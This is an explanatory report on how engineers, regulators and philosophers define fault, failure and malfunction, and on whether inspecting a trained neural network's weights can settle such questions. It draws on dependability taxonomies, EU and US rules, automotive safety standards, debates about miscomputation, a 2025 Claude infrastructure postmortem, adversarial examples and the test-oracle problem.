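# What counts as a malfunction in a learned model, and whether internal inspection can audit it

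## What do engineers and regulators mean by fault, failure and malfunction?

In everyday speech, something malfunctions when it doesn't work as it should. Engineers and lawmakers define malfunction more exactly. They wrote their definitions mostly for designed things, such as pacemakers or air traffic control software, where somebody decided what each part was for, so the definitions fit a trained neural network awkwardly.

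A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs many examples through the calculation and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Each new input then produces a series of intermediate values, called activations, and finally an output. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in 784 pixel values, transforms them through three layers of arithmetic, and produces ten numbers, one for each possible digit. Nobody wrote down the rule that separates a 4 from a 9. As Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, developers put the decision logic of conventional software into the source code, whereas a neural network derives it from data.

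So when the network reads a 4 as a 9, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The machine did exactly the arithmetic that its weights call for. Whether it is broken, and whether any strange-looking weights an auditor found would be evidence of anything, depends largely on what "fault", "failure" and "malfunction" mean.

### The chain from fault to failure

The most widely used vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a *failure* is the event of that service departing from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes back.

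A fault can exist in a system for years without causing an error. Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant; this report uses the term "latent fault". The fault becomes active when some input makes it produce an error, which may then spread from component to component until it reaches the user. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the links in this chain activation, propagation and causation. Causation makes the chain repeat, because one system's failure is a fault for the next system.

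Suppose a bank uses the digit reader on cheques, and a batch of mislabelled training images has left some weights badly set. The weights do no harm until a customer writes a 4 with a closed top. Then some activations are wrong, the network outputs a 9, and the bank's payment software, which has no bugs of its own, receives the wrong amount.

Many errors never cause a failure. Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may have redundancy, which designers often add on purpose but which can also be unintentional (they think it is hard, if not impossible, to build a system without any). Or the service may never need the part of the state that holds the error, or a later step may overwrite it. Good outputs can therefore be a misleading sign of health. When a system routinely compensates for its faults, which is called masking, it can hide a gradual loss of redundancy, and the first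 visible symptom may come when none is left. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with some way to detect the errors it hides.

Inputs that activate a fault can also be very hard to find. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when its activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and is difficult to reproduce. Most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive.

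All of this assumes that people can recognise incorrect service when they see it. The 2004 paper is more careful on this point than its later users tend to be. It defines failure relative to the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do, and treats the written specification as a description of that function that may itself be wrong. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail its users because the specification contains a fault, and people may notice only from the consequences. The paper acknowledges that failures "can be subjective and disputable". An auditor, however, seldom knows directly what was intended and has to work from a statement of what the system must or must not do. Failure below means a departure from that statement, the specification, and where the specification misses what people wanted, the fault lies in the specification.

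Yu and colleagues apply the scheme to AI systems almost unchanged. The failures they list include a service that users cannot reach and a model that generates semantically incorrect text, and the faults include flawed algorithms, poor model design and bad data. Outages are much easier to count than incorrect answers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 173 outages in 2023, according to figures they cite, and people can recognise an outage without a theory of correctness. Nobody could make a comparable count of incorrect answers without first settling what a correct answer is.

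Other sources use these words differently, which causes confusion. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the chain runs from error to fault to failure. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues, who study computers that give up some accuracy to save energy, use the words differently again.

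| What goes wrong | Avizienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in Khlaaf | Stanley-Marbell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's slip | mistake | error | (no term) |
| The defect it leaves behind | fault | fault | (no term) |
| A wrong value inside the running system | error | error | fault |
| An unacceptable output | failure | failure | error |

The rest of this report uses the 2004 terms because they suit learned models best. They distinguish a bad weight (a fault), a bad activation (an error) and a bad output (a failure). "Malfunction" is not one of the technical terms. Avizienis and colleagues mention it once, next to "breakdown", as a label that people may use for particular kinds of failure.

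### Correctness and masking

Stanley-Marbell and colleagues also supply a formal definition of correctness. They write a computation as a relation *f*, a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), where each pair means that the computation may give output *o* on input *i*. The same input can appear in several pairs, which suits a language model that picks its words partly at random. The specification is another set of pairs, *f\**, containing every output that would be acceptable for each input. The computation is correct if

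for all *i* and *o*: (*i*, *o*) ∈ *f* ⇒ (*i*, *o*) ∈ *f\**

or, in words, if everything the computation can do lies inside what the specification allows. The definition also requires *f* to have at least one output for every input. Without that condition a program that never answered would satisfy any specification at all.

By this strict standard, one wrong pair among billions makes *f* incorrect, so a digit reader that everybody expects to misread the occasional scrawl can never be correct. For such systems people usually use a rate of wrong answers instead, or some measure of the distance between *f* and *f\**, which is what Stanley-Marbell and colleagues mean by accuracy. Correctness also depends only on the set of pairs, so two networks with the same pairs are equally correct even if their weights are quite different.

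It leaves open where *f\** comes from. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues note that a common choice is to use an existing program as its own specification. That makes sense when engineers want a smaller copy of a program they already trust, since they can check the copy against the original. It is useless for a newly trained network, because every network matches itself, including the one that reads 4 as 9. The standard then has to come from elsewhere, such as labels or a human judge. Testers call this source a test oracle.

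We can include errors by splitting *f* into two steps. The first step, *g*, turns the input into an intermediate value *m*, and the second, *h*, turns *m* into the output. In a toy case, *g*(*x*) = 2*x* + 1, and *h*(*m*) is 1 if *m* is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The specification requires a 1 when *x* is 2 or more and a 0 when it is less, and the two steps together meet it. Then a stray particle flips one bit of memory, changing the weight in *g* from 2 (binary 10) to 3 (binary 11), and the machine computes 3*x* + 1 instead.

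| *x* | Intended *m* | Actual *m* | Required output | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fault stays latent |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | error, masked by *h* |
| 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | failure |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 | error, masked by *h* |

With an input of 0, the altered weight has no effect. With 1 or 3, the intermediate value is wrong but stays on the correct side of the threshold, so *h* still gives the right answer. Only inputs from 4/3 up to (but not including) 2 produce a wrong output. If the system receives only whole numbers, a tester who checks its outputs will never detect the flipped bit.

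Masking depends on the specification as much as on the machinery. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues give the example of a step counter that uses a motion sensor. Its algorithm counted 19 steps in one stretch of data. When they replaced 5% of the sensor samples with zeros, to imitate a sensor that cuts out occasionally, the intermediate signals changed visibly, but the final count stayed relatively close to the original. Even a small discrepancy is a failure if the specification requires the exact count, but it may not be one if the specification allows an error of a step or two, which most wearers would accept.

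In the toy case, an *m* of 4 when *x* is 1 is wrong only by comparison with *g*, because the specification does not mention *m*. Under the formal definition, an intermediate value is anomalous when the pair (*i*, *m*) does not belong to *g*, so whoever applies the definition must already know what *g* should be. An engineer who designed the two steps knows this. For a trained network, anyone can detect damage that happens after training by comparing the weights with a saved copy, but there is usually no statement of what the weights should have been. If training itself had produced the 3, *f\** would give no grounds for calling it wrong on whole-number inputs.

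### What regulators take as the standard

Legal definitions of malfunction mostly judge a product against its maker's claims rather than by its internal workings. The clearest US example is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the rules under which manufacturers, importers and hospitals report problems with medical devices. Section 803.3 of title 21 defines a malfunction as the failure of a device "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". Performance specifications include every claim in the device's labelling, and intended performance refers to the use for which the device is labelled or marketed. A neighbouring rule in the Code applies much the same standard to "device failure".

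A manufacturer must report a malfunction, even if nobody was hurt, when a repeat of it, in that device or a similar one that the company sells, would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to help bring that about. That test was still in force in the version of the Code of Federal Regulations current to 9 July 2026, where *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* applies it to importers and gives them 30 calendar days to notify the manufacturer.

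The American rules also list malfunction and "improper or inadequate design" as separate ways in which a device may contribute to a death or injury. This suggests that a device can perform exactly as its label describes and still harm someone because it was poorly designed. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad design can itself amount to a malfunction.

The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident" or "malfunctioning". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as medical devices or critical infrastructure) to report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunctioning counts as serious if it results, even indirectly, in someone's death or serious harm to their health, in serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed, in a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or in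 serious damage to property or the environment.

In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) interprets "incident" as an unplanned deviation in the characteristics of performance. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission interprets "malfunction" as covering cases where the system does not perform as intended or falls below the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation. The draft does not require a sharp distinction between the two terms. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

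Those two parts of the definition of "malfunction" can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a scan reader misses a tumour, and its documentation gives a detection rate of 90%. The miss is consistent with the documentation. Yet misclassification is one of the draft's own examples, and the provider could hardly claim that it intended the system to miss this patient's tumour. The draft also counts indirect harm, and gives a similar case in which a physician relies on a system's misreading of a medical image and makes the wrong diagnosis. Whether the miss is a malfunction or part of the accepted error rate depends on whether we judge single outputs or long-run performance, and inspecting the network would not settle that choice.

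Much therefore depends on what the provider has written about the system. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that another Commission draft, of 19 May 2026, treats a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. That gives an auditor a clear standard for a scan reader but a much less clear one for a general-purpose model, whose provider may promise help with nearly anything and commit to little about any one task.

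None of this is quite settled law in practice. The wording above comes from draft incident guidance, which the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page dates to 26 September 2025, and the final text may differ. The Commission invited comments until 7 November. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In June, Mondaq listed these as the expected dates, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is unclear how much effect the reporting duty can have in the meantime.

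Product liability law uses a different standard. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which counts software as a product, treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker's documentation can inform that expectation but does not determine it. A system may therefore be defective even if it performs exactly as documented, and may not be defective if it misses its documented accuracy without endangering anyone. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. A malfunction can serve as evidence of a defect. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts this. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985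 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

### Why road vehicles have two safety standards

The car industry has gone furthest in treating harm without malfunction as a separate category. ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction here is a failure of the system or behaviour that departs from its design intent. The standard covers hardware that wears out or suffers random damage. It also covers systematic failures, which Khlaaf explains have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Software failures are systematic. For example, a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment, has nothing to do with worn components,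 and hardware failure rates give little information about it.

Driver assistance exposed a gap in this scheme. An emergency braking system might not brake for a pale lorry against a bright sky, even though its camera and processor are undamaged and its code matches its design. Under ISO 26262, there may be nothing to investigate. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards caused by incomplete specifications, limits in the system's performance and foreseeable misuse by drivers. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They then work to make the known hazards acceptable, and use analysis and road testing to find enough of the unknown ones to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable.

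Khlaaf uses the same idea to argue that AI developers have tended to equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended, whereas safety engineers also look for harm from a system that meets its specification. Her example is an automated car that must move into the correct lane for a turn. It could meet that requirement by cutting in front of someone, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

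The 2004 vocabulary covers the lorry case because it defines failure relative to intended function and allows for faults in the specification. By that definition, the braking system failed. "Nothing has malfunctioned" is true only in the narrower sense that the system did not depart from its written design.

The boundary between the two standards is hard to draw for a trained network. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs. If a memory fault has corrupted its weights, the case falls under ISO 26262. A bug in the data pipeline that discarded every training image of a wheelchair looks like a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 also covers. If the developers never collected such images and were not required to, the case falls more naturally under ISO 21448. But the last two cases could produce the same training set and therefore the same weights, so an engineer who could examine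 only the finished network could not tell which standard applied.

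## Can a trained network malfunction, or are all its errors design errors?

Suppose a carmaker fits 100,000 cars with the pedestrian detector that misses people in wheelchairs. Replacing one car's detector would not help, because every copy has the same weights and misses the same people. A worn brake pad, by contrast, makes one car brake worse than others of its model. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) treat this difference as important. They argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction at all, and that what people call software malfunctions are mistakes by designers.

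Their argument was about conventional programs. Whether it applies to a trained network depends partly on whether anyone designed what the network does.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

An artefact *dysfunctions*, in their terms, if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it fails to start the car more often than intact motors of the same type. An old, cracked windscreen wiper dysfunctions because it leaves streaks. The expectation depends on the type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses still works properly if it hits about as often as other cheap dart guns. A sound anti-aircraft missile can also miss, and a missile is dysfunctional only if it *cannot* hit the kind of target it was built for.

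An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Floridi and colleagues give two examples from product recalls: a film camera that took good pictures but overheated, and a gas range that cooked properly but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield. Every range of that model had the same problem, so the relevant comparison is with other models that do not scorch the floor, rather than with another range of the same model.

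The scorched floor differs from car exhaust because it is avoidable. Burning petrol produces unwanted fumes, so a car that pollutes is not misfunctioning as long as buyers cannot get a comparable alternative with reasonable effort. Floridi and colleagues allow that this verdict may change as clean vehicles spread, even though the old cars themselves will not have changed.

They treat a safe temperature as a constraint on how the camera does its job, rather than as part of the job. Khlaaf's rule that a car changing lanes must not force others to brake hard is the same sort of constraint. One could object that the camera's job is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would make the overheating camera simply dysfunctional. They reply that the list of things a camera must not do is endless, so any such definition of its function would be incomplete.

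### Why a copy of a program cannot be worse than its siblings

Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies two whole numbers, *x* \* *y*, but mistakenly writes one that computes *x* + *y*. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7, and no copy is less reliable than the others. Floridi and colleagues conclude from this that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. They add that, strictly, we should judge the copy against *x* + *y*, which it computes perfectly, and that the mistake is the programmer's. If a scratched disc corrupts one copy, they are inclined to blame the hardware, although they call the point debatable. If a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, garbles a correct program, they blame the compiler.

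They argue similarly that a copy cannot misfunction. In 2008, a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not boot. Every copy of the patch had the same name clash, so there were no normal copies for comparison.

Their remaining thesis allows for a limited kind of malfunction, in which a whole software type misfunctions compared with another type that does the same job. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. OpenOffice Writer does not do this, so this version of Word misfunctions as a word processor. If Word were the only word processor, one could still compare it with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting. Even so, they doubt that this is genuine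 malfunction, because one can always trace the trouble to an error in the design or specification.

The weak point is the claim that we should judge the adding program against addition, because any program passes when it serves as its own specification. The definition of dysfunction also refers to what one can "justifiably" expect, but Floridi and colleagues postpone a full account of this. A buyer who reads "multiplies two numbers" on the box seems justified in expecting 12. If that expectation counts, all the copies dysfunction. Floridi and colleagues avoid this result by comparing copies only with each other, yet they also warn against judging a broken dart gun by other broken dart guns.

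For a trained network, the obvious type is a particular set of weights. If the digit reader reads a closed 4 as a 9, every copy does so and none dysfunctions. But Floridi and colleagues also allow a type to be an instance of a wider type, and a trained network has one that ordinary software lacks, which is its training recipe. A developer can train the same architecture on the same images ten times, each time from different random starting weights, and get ten different networks. If nine read closed 4s correctly and one does not, that one is worse than one would expect from the recipe. It is defective by that comparison even though it matches its own weights exactly, and nothing inside it determines which comparison to use.

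Comparison between copies gives an even stranger result for physical damage. If a flipped bit damages one server's copy, that copy may do worse than the rest, and comparing the copies reveals the damage. If a technician then copies the damaged file to every other server, the copies agree again, so by this standard the dysfunction has disappeared, although more users now get bad answers. The sensible reply is that the type is still the file the developer released, but this relies on a record of what the developer released, which the weights do not contain.

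### Can a computation itself go wrong?

Fresco and Primiero, two of the three philosophers, had earlier used a broader category. Their paper *Miscomputation* (2013) classifies errors by the level at which they arise in the design and implementation of a computer system. Malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation in this scheme. The main division, which goes back to Alan Turing, is between errors of functioning, such as a broken component, and errors of design.

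*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017) paraphrases some of their finer categories. A "slip" is a typo or similar accident in carrying out the right idea. A "failure" is the right idea poorly encoded, a much narrower meaning than engineers give the word. A "mistake" is an error in thinking through the specification. These labels work for the code that surrounds a network. A typing error in a script that loads training images is a slip, and a scoring rule that rewards the wrong outcome is probably a mistake. But training can leave a network unable to read closed 4s even when the code contains no typo and everybody agreed on what a 4 looks like. The categories don't fit this fault because they describe errors people make in specifying and writing programs, and the weights were set by training.

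Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects the whole category. He starts from Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, in which a computer is a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. Dewhurst stresses that the machine has no access to its designer's intentions. It follows the rule its physical structure embodies, so a working machine with a bad program executes that program correctly.

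Broken hardware looks like a harder case for Dewhurst, and in 2014 he still counted it as miscomputation. In our numerical version of his logic gate example, the gate adds two input voltages, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5. It therefore computes AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If wear lowers the threshold to 0.5, the gate outputs 1 when *either* input is 1, which is OR. Dewhurst grants that the worn gate may be a malfunctioning component but now denies that it miscomputes, because it computes OR without error. A gate too damaged to produce any output isn't computing, so it isn't miscomputing either.

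A simple artificial neuron is such a gate, with a threshold that training adjusts. If training sets one neuron's threshold to 0.5 and a memory fault sets another's to the same value, the two will behave identically. Dewhurst's view explains why checking the arithmetic would not distinguish them, but it is less helpful for deciding which one to repair. Although he allows that the worn gate may be malfunctioning, that judgement needs a standard for the gate, which his account of computation does not provide.

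Some philosophers think computation must involve representation, and Dewhurst admits that they might count certain misrepresentations as miscomputations. *The Importance of Miscomputation*, an online essay defending the mechanistic account, treats the two as separate because a system can compute correctly while manipulating misrepresentations. The digit reader plausibly does this when its arithmetic is correct but its activations represent a 4 as a 9.

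Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps miscomputation as a category by separating what a system computes from what it should compute. The system's internal structure determines what it computes, including what it would do with inputs it never receives. Something outside the system, such as a designer's intention, an evolutionary history or the needs of a larger system, determines what it should compute. Miscomputation is a mismatch between the two, as when the worn gate computes OR but should compute AND. Dewhurst accepts that mismatches of this kind explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the dispute is partly over the word "miscomputation".

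Their views lead to the following verdicts, with the two network cases added by extension.

| Case | Floridi and colleagues | Dewhurst | Tucker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program adds where its author wanted multiplication | design error | design error; it computes *x* + *y* correctly | miscomputation |
| Every copy of a network reads a closed 4 as a 9 | design error; no copy dysfunctions | design error | miscomputation, if an outside norm requires a 4 |
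| A flipped bit changes what one copy computes | hardware malfunction | hardware malfunction; the copy computes a new function correctly | miscomputation |
| A server loses power | hardware malfunction | no computation | no computation |

Tucker's division is the most useful for an auditor. Knowing all the weights would in principle reveal what a network computes, but not what it should compute. Tucker lets readers choose their favourite account of the outside standard that settles the second question. He also notes that two people may intend different functions for one device, which could then miscompute by one person's standard but not the other's. A general-purpose language model has a developer, many business customers and millions of users, so such conflicts must be common.

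### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to report poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces these to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims to give users the same quality on each, which provided a fairly definite standard for comparing one copy with another.

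The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The share rose after a routine change on 29 August spread the load differently, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

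On 25 August, a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt a language model's choice of words. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

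The remaining bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token in a setting where they should always have chosen it. The engineers added a workaround. The cause was that some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been masking a latent fault in the compiler for the TPU chips. The fault affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of fault elusive. Anthropic's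 own evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

An auditor who compared Claude's weights with a saved copy would presumably have found nothing wrong. The compiler bug caused errors after the network had calculated its probabilities, when the system used them to choose a token.

The software did not malfunction here either, on a strict reading of Floridi and colleagues. People wrote the routing code and the configuration, and every copy of the compiler had the same defect, so these were all design errors. The chips were not at fault. Yet some customers got worse answers than others from what was nominally the same model. This matches the definition of dysfunction if we apply it to the whole running service and not only to a file on a disc. The corrupted characters and the compiler bug fit that definition best. The misrouted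 requests are a less certain fit, because Anthropic does not say whether the long-text servers ran the same weights.

### Who designed a learned function?

Floridi and colleagues hold designers alone responsible for design errors. In the adding program, one can identify the wrong operation and the person who wrote it. This is harder when a network misreads a 4, because its developers chose the architecture and the training images but not the weights.

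If we count training as part of the design, every badly set weight becomes a design error by definition, and "design error" no longer identifies a decision that someone should have made differently. We could instead treat training as manufacture. Dewhurst allows for this when he says that the immediate designer of a faulty product may be a system as well as a person. But a training run also follows its code exactly, so to say that it made a bad network, we need a standard for networks, which is what we were looking for.

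Petricek presents the problem as a dialogue between a teacher and a class of programmers. In January 2016, Google Translate's Ukrainian-to-Russian translations began to render "Russia" as "Mordor" and the name of Russia's foreign minister as "sad little horse". The program had learned these terms from the language some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. Tau, a pupil who believes in mathematical proof, objects that this is not an error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Omega, a musician, answers that the real specification must have been to translate accurately. Tau thinks that is closer to a marketing slogan than to a specification.

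The teacher then asks how Google fixed it. The class can only guess, but Beta, who wants programming to be proper engineering, thinks the program contained a mistake if Google had to change the algorithm, whereas if Google removed the offending text from the training data, the program was fine and the data were a bad input. Epsilon finds it strange that the repair should decide whether there had been an error, and she seems right, since the translation was equally bad either way. Beta then makes a better suggestion, that developers who treat the data as separate from the program need a specification for the data too. They could apply it before anything goes wrong, but it would still have to anticipate Mordor, and Epsilon doubts that anybody can know when a specification is complete.

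### Three standards for one attention head

Developers have intentions for a translation system as a whole but seldom for its individual parts, which are what an auditor sees when looking inside.

An attention head is a component of the transformer networks behind most language models. For each position in a text, it gives weights to the earlier positions and carries information forward from those with high weights. Suppose that training on general text has shaped one head for copying. When "Dr Okafor was late" has already appeared and the text reaches "Dr" again, the head finds the word that followed it last time and makes "Okafor" more probable. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to label customer reviews as positive or negative. Copying does not help with this task, and the later layers stop using the head's output. The head still finds the earlier word, but removing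 the head would not change any label.

If the standard is the developer's intention, there is little basis for judging whether this head malfunctions, because no engineer assigned it the job of copying or knew that it would learn to copy. The engineers did intend heads in general to move information between positions, and this one still does. Other people's intentions could matter too. Dewhurst notes that a computer virus makes the host machine malfunction, yet the machine works very well from the virus author's point of view.

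The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander offer a standard based on selection, which does not require a designer. Floridi and colleagues quote Neander as saying that a biological part functions properly if it can do what it was selected for. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to, because natural selection favoured pumping in earlier hearts. Similarly, copying would be this head's function even though nobody assigned it.

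Whether the head now malfunctions depends on how we describe its function. It can still find the earlier word and pass it on, so it works if that is what it was selected to do. But if it was selected to make the repeated word more probable, it malfunctions, because the later layers no longer use its output. Neander recommends the lowest level of description that applies, which favours saying that the head works. However, fine-tuning is also a kind of selection, and a more recent one, so the head may have lost its function, like an organ that a species no longer needs.

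The comparison with evolution is also loose. Natural selection favours some organisms' descendants over others', whereas training repeatedly adjusts one network, so the head has no ancestors. A defender could answer that training strengthened the head *because* copying reduced the network's prediction errors, which explains the head's presence much as natural selection explains a trait's. To check this, an auditor would need saved copies of the network from different stages of training, because the final weights do not show why they have the values they do.

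A part may also do what it was selected for and still cause harm because its surroundings have changed. Dewhurst uses an example from Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, in which a child learns aggressive behaviour to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer one. Dewhurst thinks this resembles a design error more than a malfunction. A model trained to read scans from one hospital's machines and then used at another hospital is in a similar position.

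A part's causal-role function does not depend on its history. According to Tucker, citing Robert Cummins, something a part tends to do is its function if we need it to explain what the larger system does. Hearts both pump and make a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain circulation. The unused head contributes nothing to the labels, so by this standard it has no function and cannot malfunction. This standard is the easiest to apply by internal inspection. An auditor can remove the head and see whether the outputs change, although this test covers only the inputs tried.

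Damage is a problem for this approach. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a memory fault made the head look one word too far along, so that the model wrote "Dr was". The altered head explains the garbled text just as well as the healthy head explained the good text, so it seems to have acquired a new function rather than malfunctioned. Millikan made this objection to Cummins, and Paul Davies replied that historical functions account for malfunction no better. Tucker avoids the problem by using causal roles only to describe what a system does. He takes the standard for what it should do from elsewhere, which for the head means returning to the developer's intentions or the history of training.

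### Are adversarial examples errors?

The same standards can give different results for outputs that look like plain mistakes. An image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a panda can label it a gibbon after researchers add a pattern too faint for people to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Early on, many suspected that the classifiers were reacting to noise.

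The computer scientist Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues tested this. They trained a classifier and altered images so that it mislabelled them. Then they trained a second classifier on only the altered images, with those wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set would have looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog marked "cat", for example. Yet the second classifier reliably gave the correct labels to ordinary photographs. The faint patterns that led the first classifier to label a dog "cat" must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats and help to predict the label.

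On this evidence, the classifier that outputs "gibbon" is responding to patterns that predict labels, as training selected it to do. The output is still wrong by the developer's standard, because the picture shows a panda. Ilyas described this to Communications of the ACM as "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

Critics pointed out that the wrong labels came from a classifier that had itself learned from correct ones, so its knowledge might have leaked into the second classifier. The group conceded this but answered that only the faint patterns could have carried the knowledge across. The patterns may also be artefacts of the way networks process images, but an artefact can mislead in one setting and be useful in another. When a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, a listener who thinks the horn itself has changed is mistaken, but weather forecasters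 use the same effect to measure speed. Whether relying on such a pattern is an error depends on what people use it for and how well they understand its source.

Floridi and colleagues' test, which asks whether a side effect is avoidable, may be more practical. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes a training set from which the researchers had tried to remove the faint patterns. Classifiers trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. If making a classifier harder to fool always reduces its accuracy, the weakness is unavoidable, more like car exhaust than a scorched floor, and so not a misfunction. If someone found a way to avoid that loss of accuracy, the classifiers already in use would be misfunctioning, even though their weights had not changed.

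## How do specifications and tests decide what counts as a defect?

Before a bank buys the digit reader, it could test the network on old cheques and count the mistakes. To do that, it needs to know which digit each customer wrote, and almost anyone can tell by looking at the cheque. Most of the work that people now give to learned models is harder to check. Testers have found several substitutes for a known right answer, but all of them sometimes pass bad outputs or fail good ones.

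### The oracle problem

In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described some programs as non-testable because people write them to find answers they don't yet have, and so have nothing to compare the output with. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications on test oracles, which are ways of judging whether a program's output is correct. They concluded that the lack of oracles holds back automated testing in general, since a computer can generate millions of test inputs but a person or another program still has to judge the outputs.

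Learned models almost by definition lack a written rule to test against. Developers train a network to read digits because nobody can write down the rule for doing so. People can still check the network's answers by looking at the digits, but they can't immediately check a model that predicts which borrowers will default, because the outcome may be years away. When a model summarises a contract, there is no single correct summary, and two careful lawyers might disagree about whether a particular one is adequate.

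Barr and colleagues write an oracle as a function *D* that accepts or rejects a piece of behaviour *a*, and that may give no verdict in some cases. They compare it with *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct:

*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct:

*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

Test oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes the two mistakes that result. An unsound oracle causes a miss, in which the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong. An incomplete oracle causes a false alarm, in which the tester believes that the program failed although it behaved properly. Kaner therefore defines an oracle as a tool that *helps* a tester decide whether a program passed, with no promise that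 the decision will be right.

Some oracles need no specification. For example, a crash is a defect whatever the program is for. Such oracles seldom help with a neural network, because a digit reader that misreads a 4 still returns ten well-formed numbers.

The usual oracle for a learned model is a labelled test set. People write down the right answer for each input, and any output that differs from it counts as a failure. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* why this rarely works for language models. Their answers depend heavily on how a user phrases a question, and failures can be rare, so a tester may need millions of inputs to gain much confidence. Few organisations can pay people to label that many. Several answers may be acceptable, and the labellers may not agree on which. Companies that adapt an existing model often have no labelled data, because they didn't need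 any to build the product.

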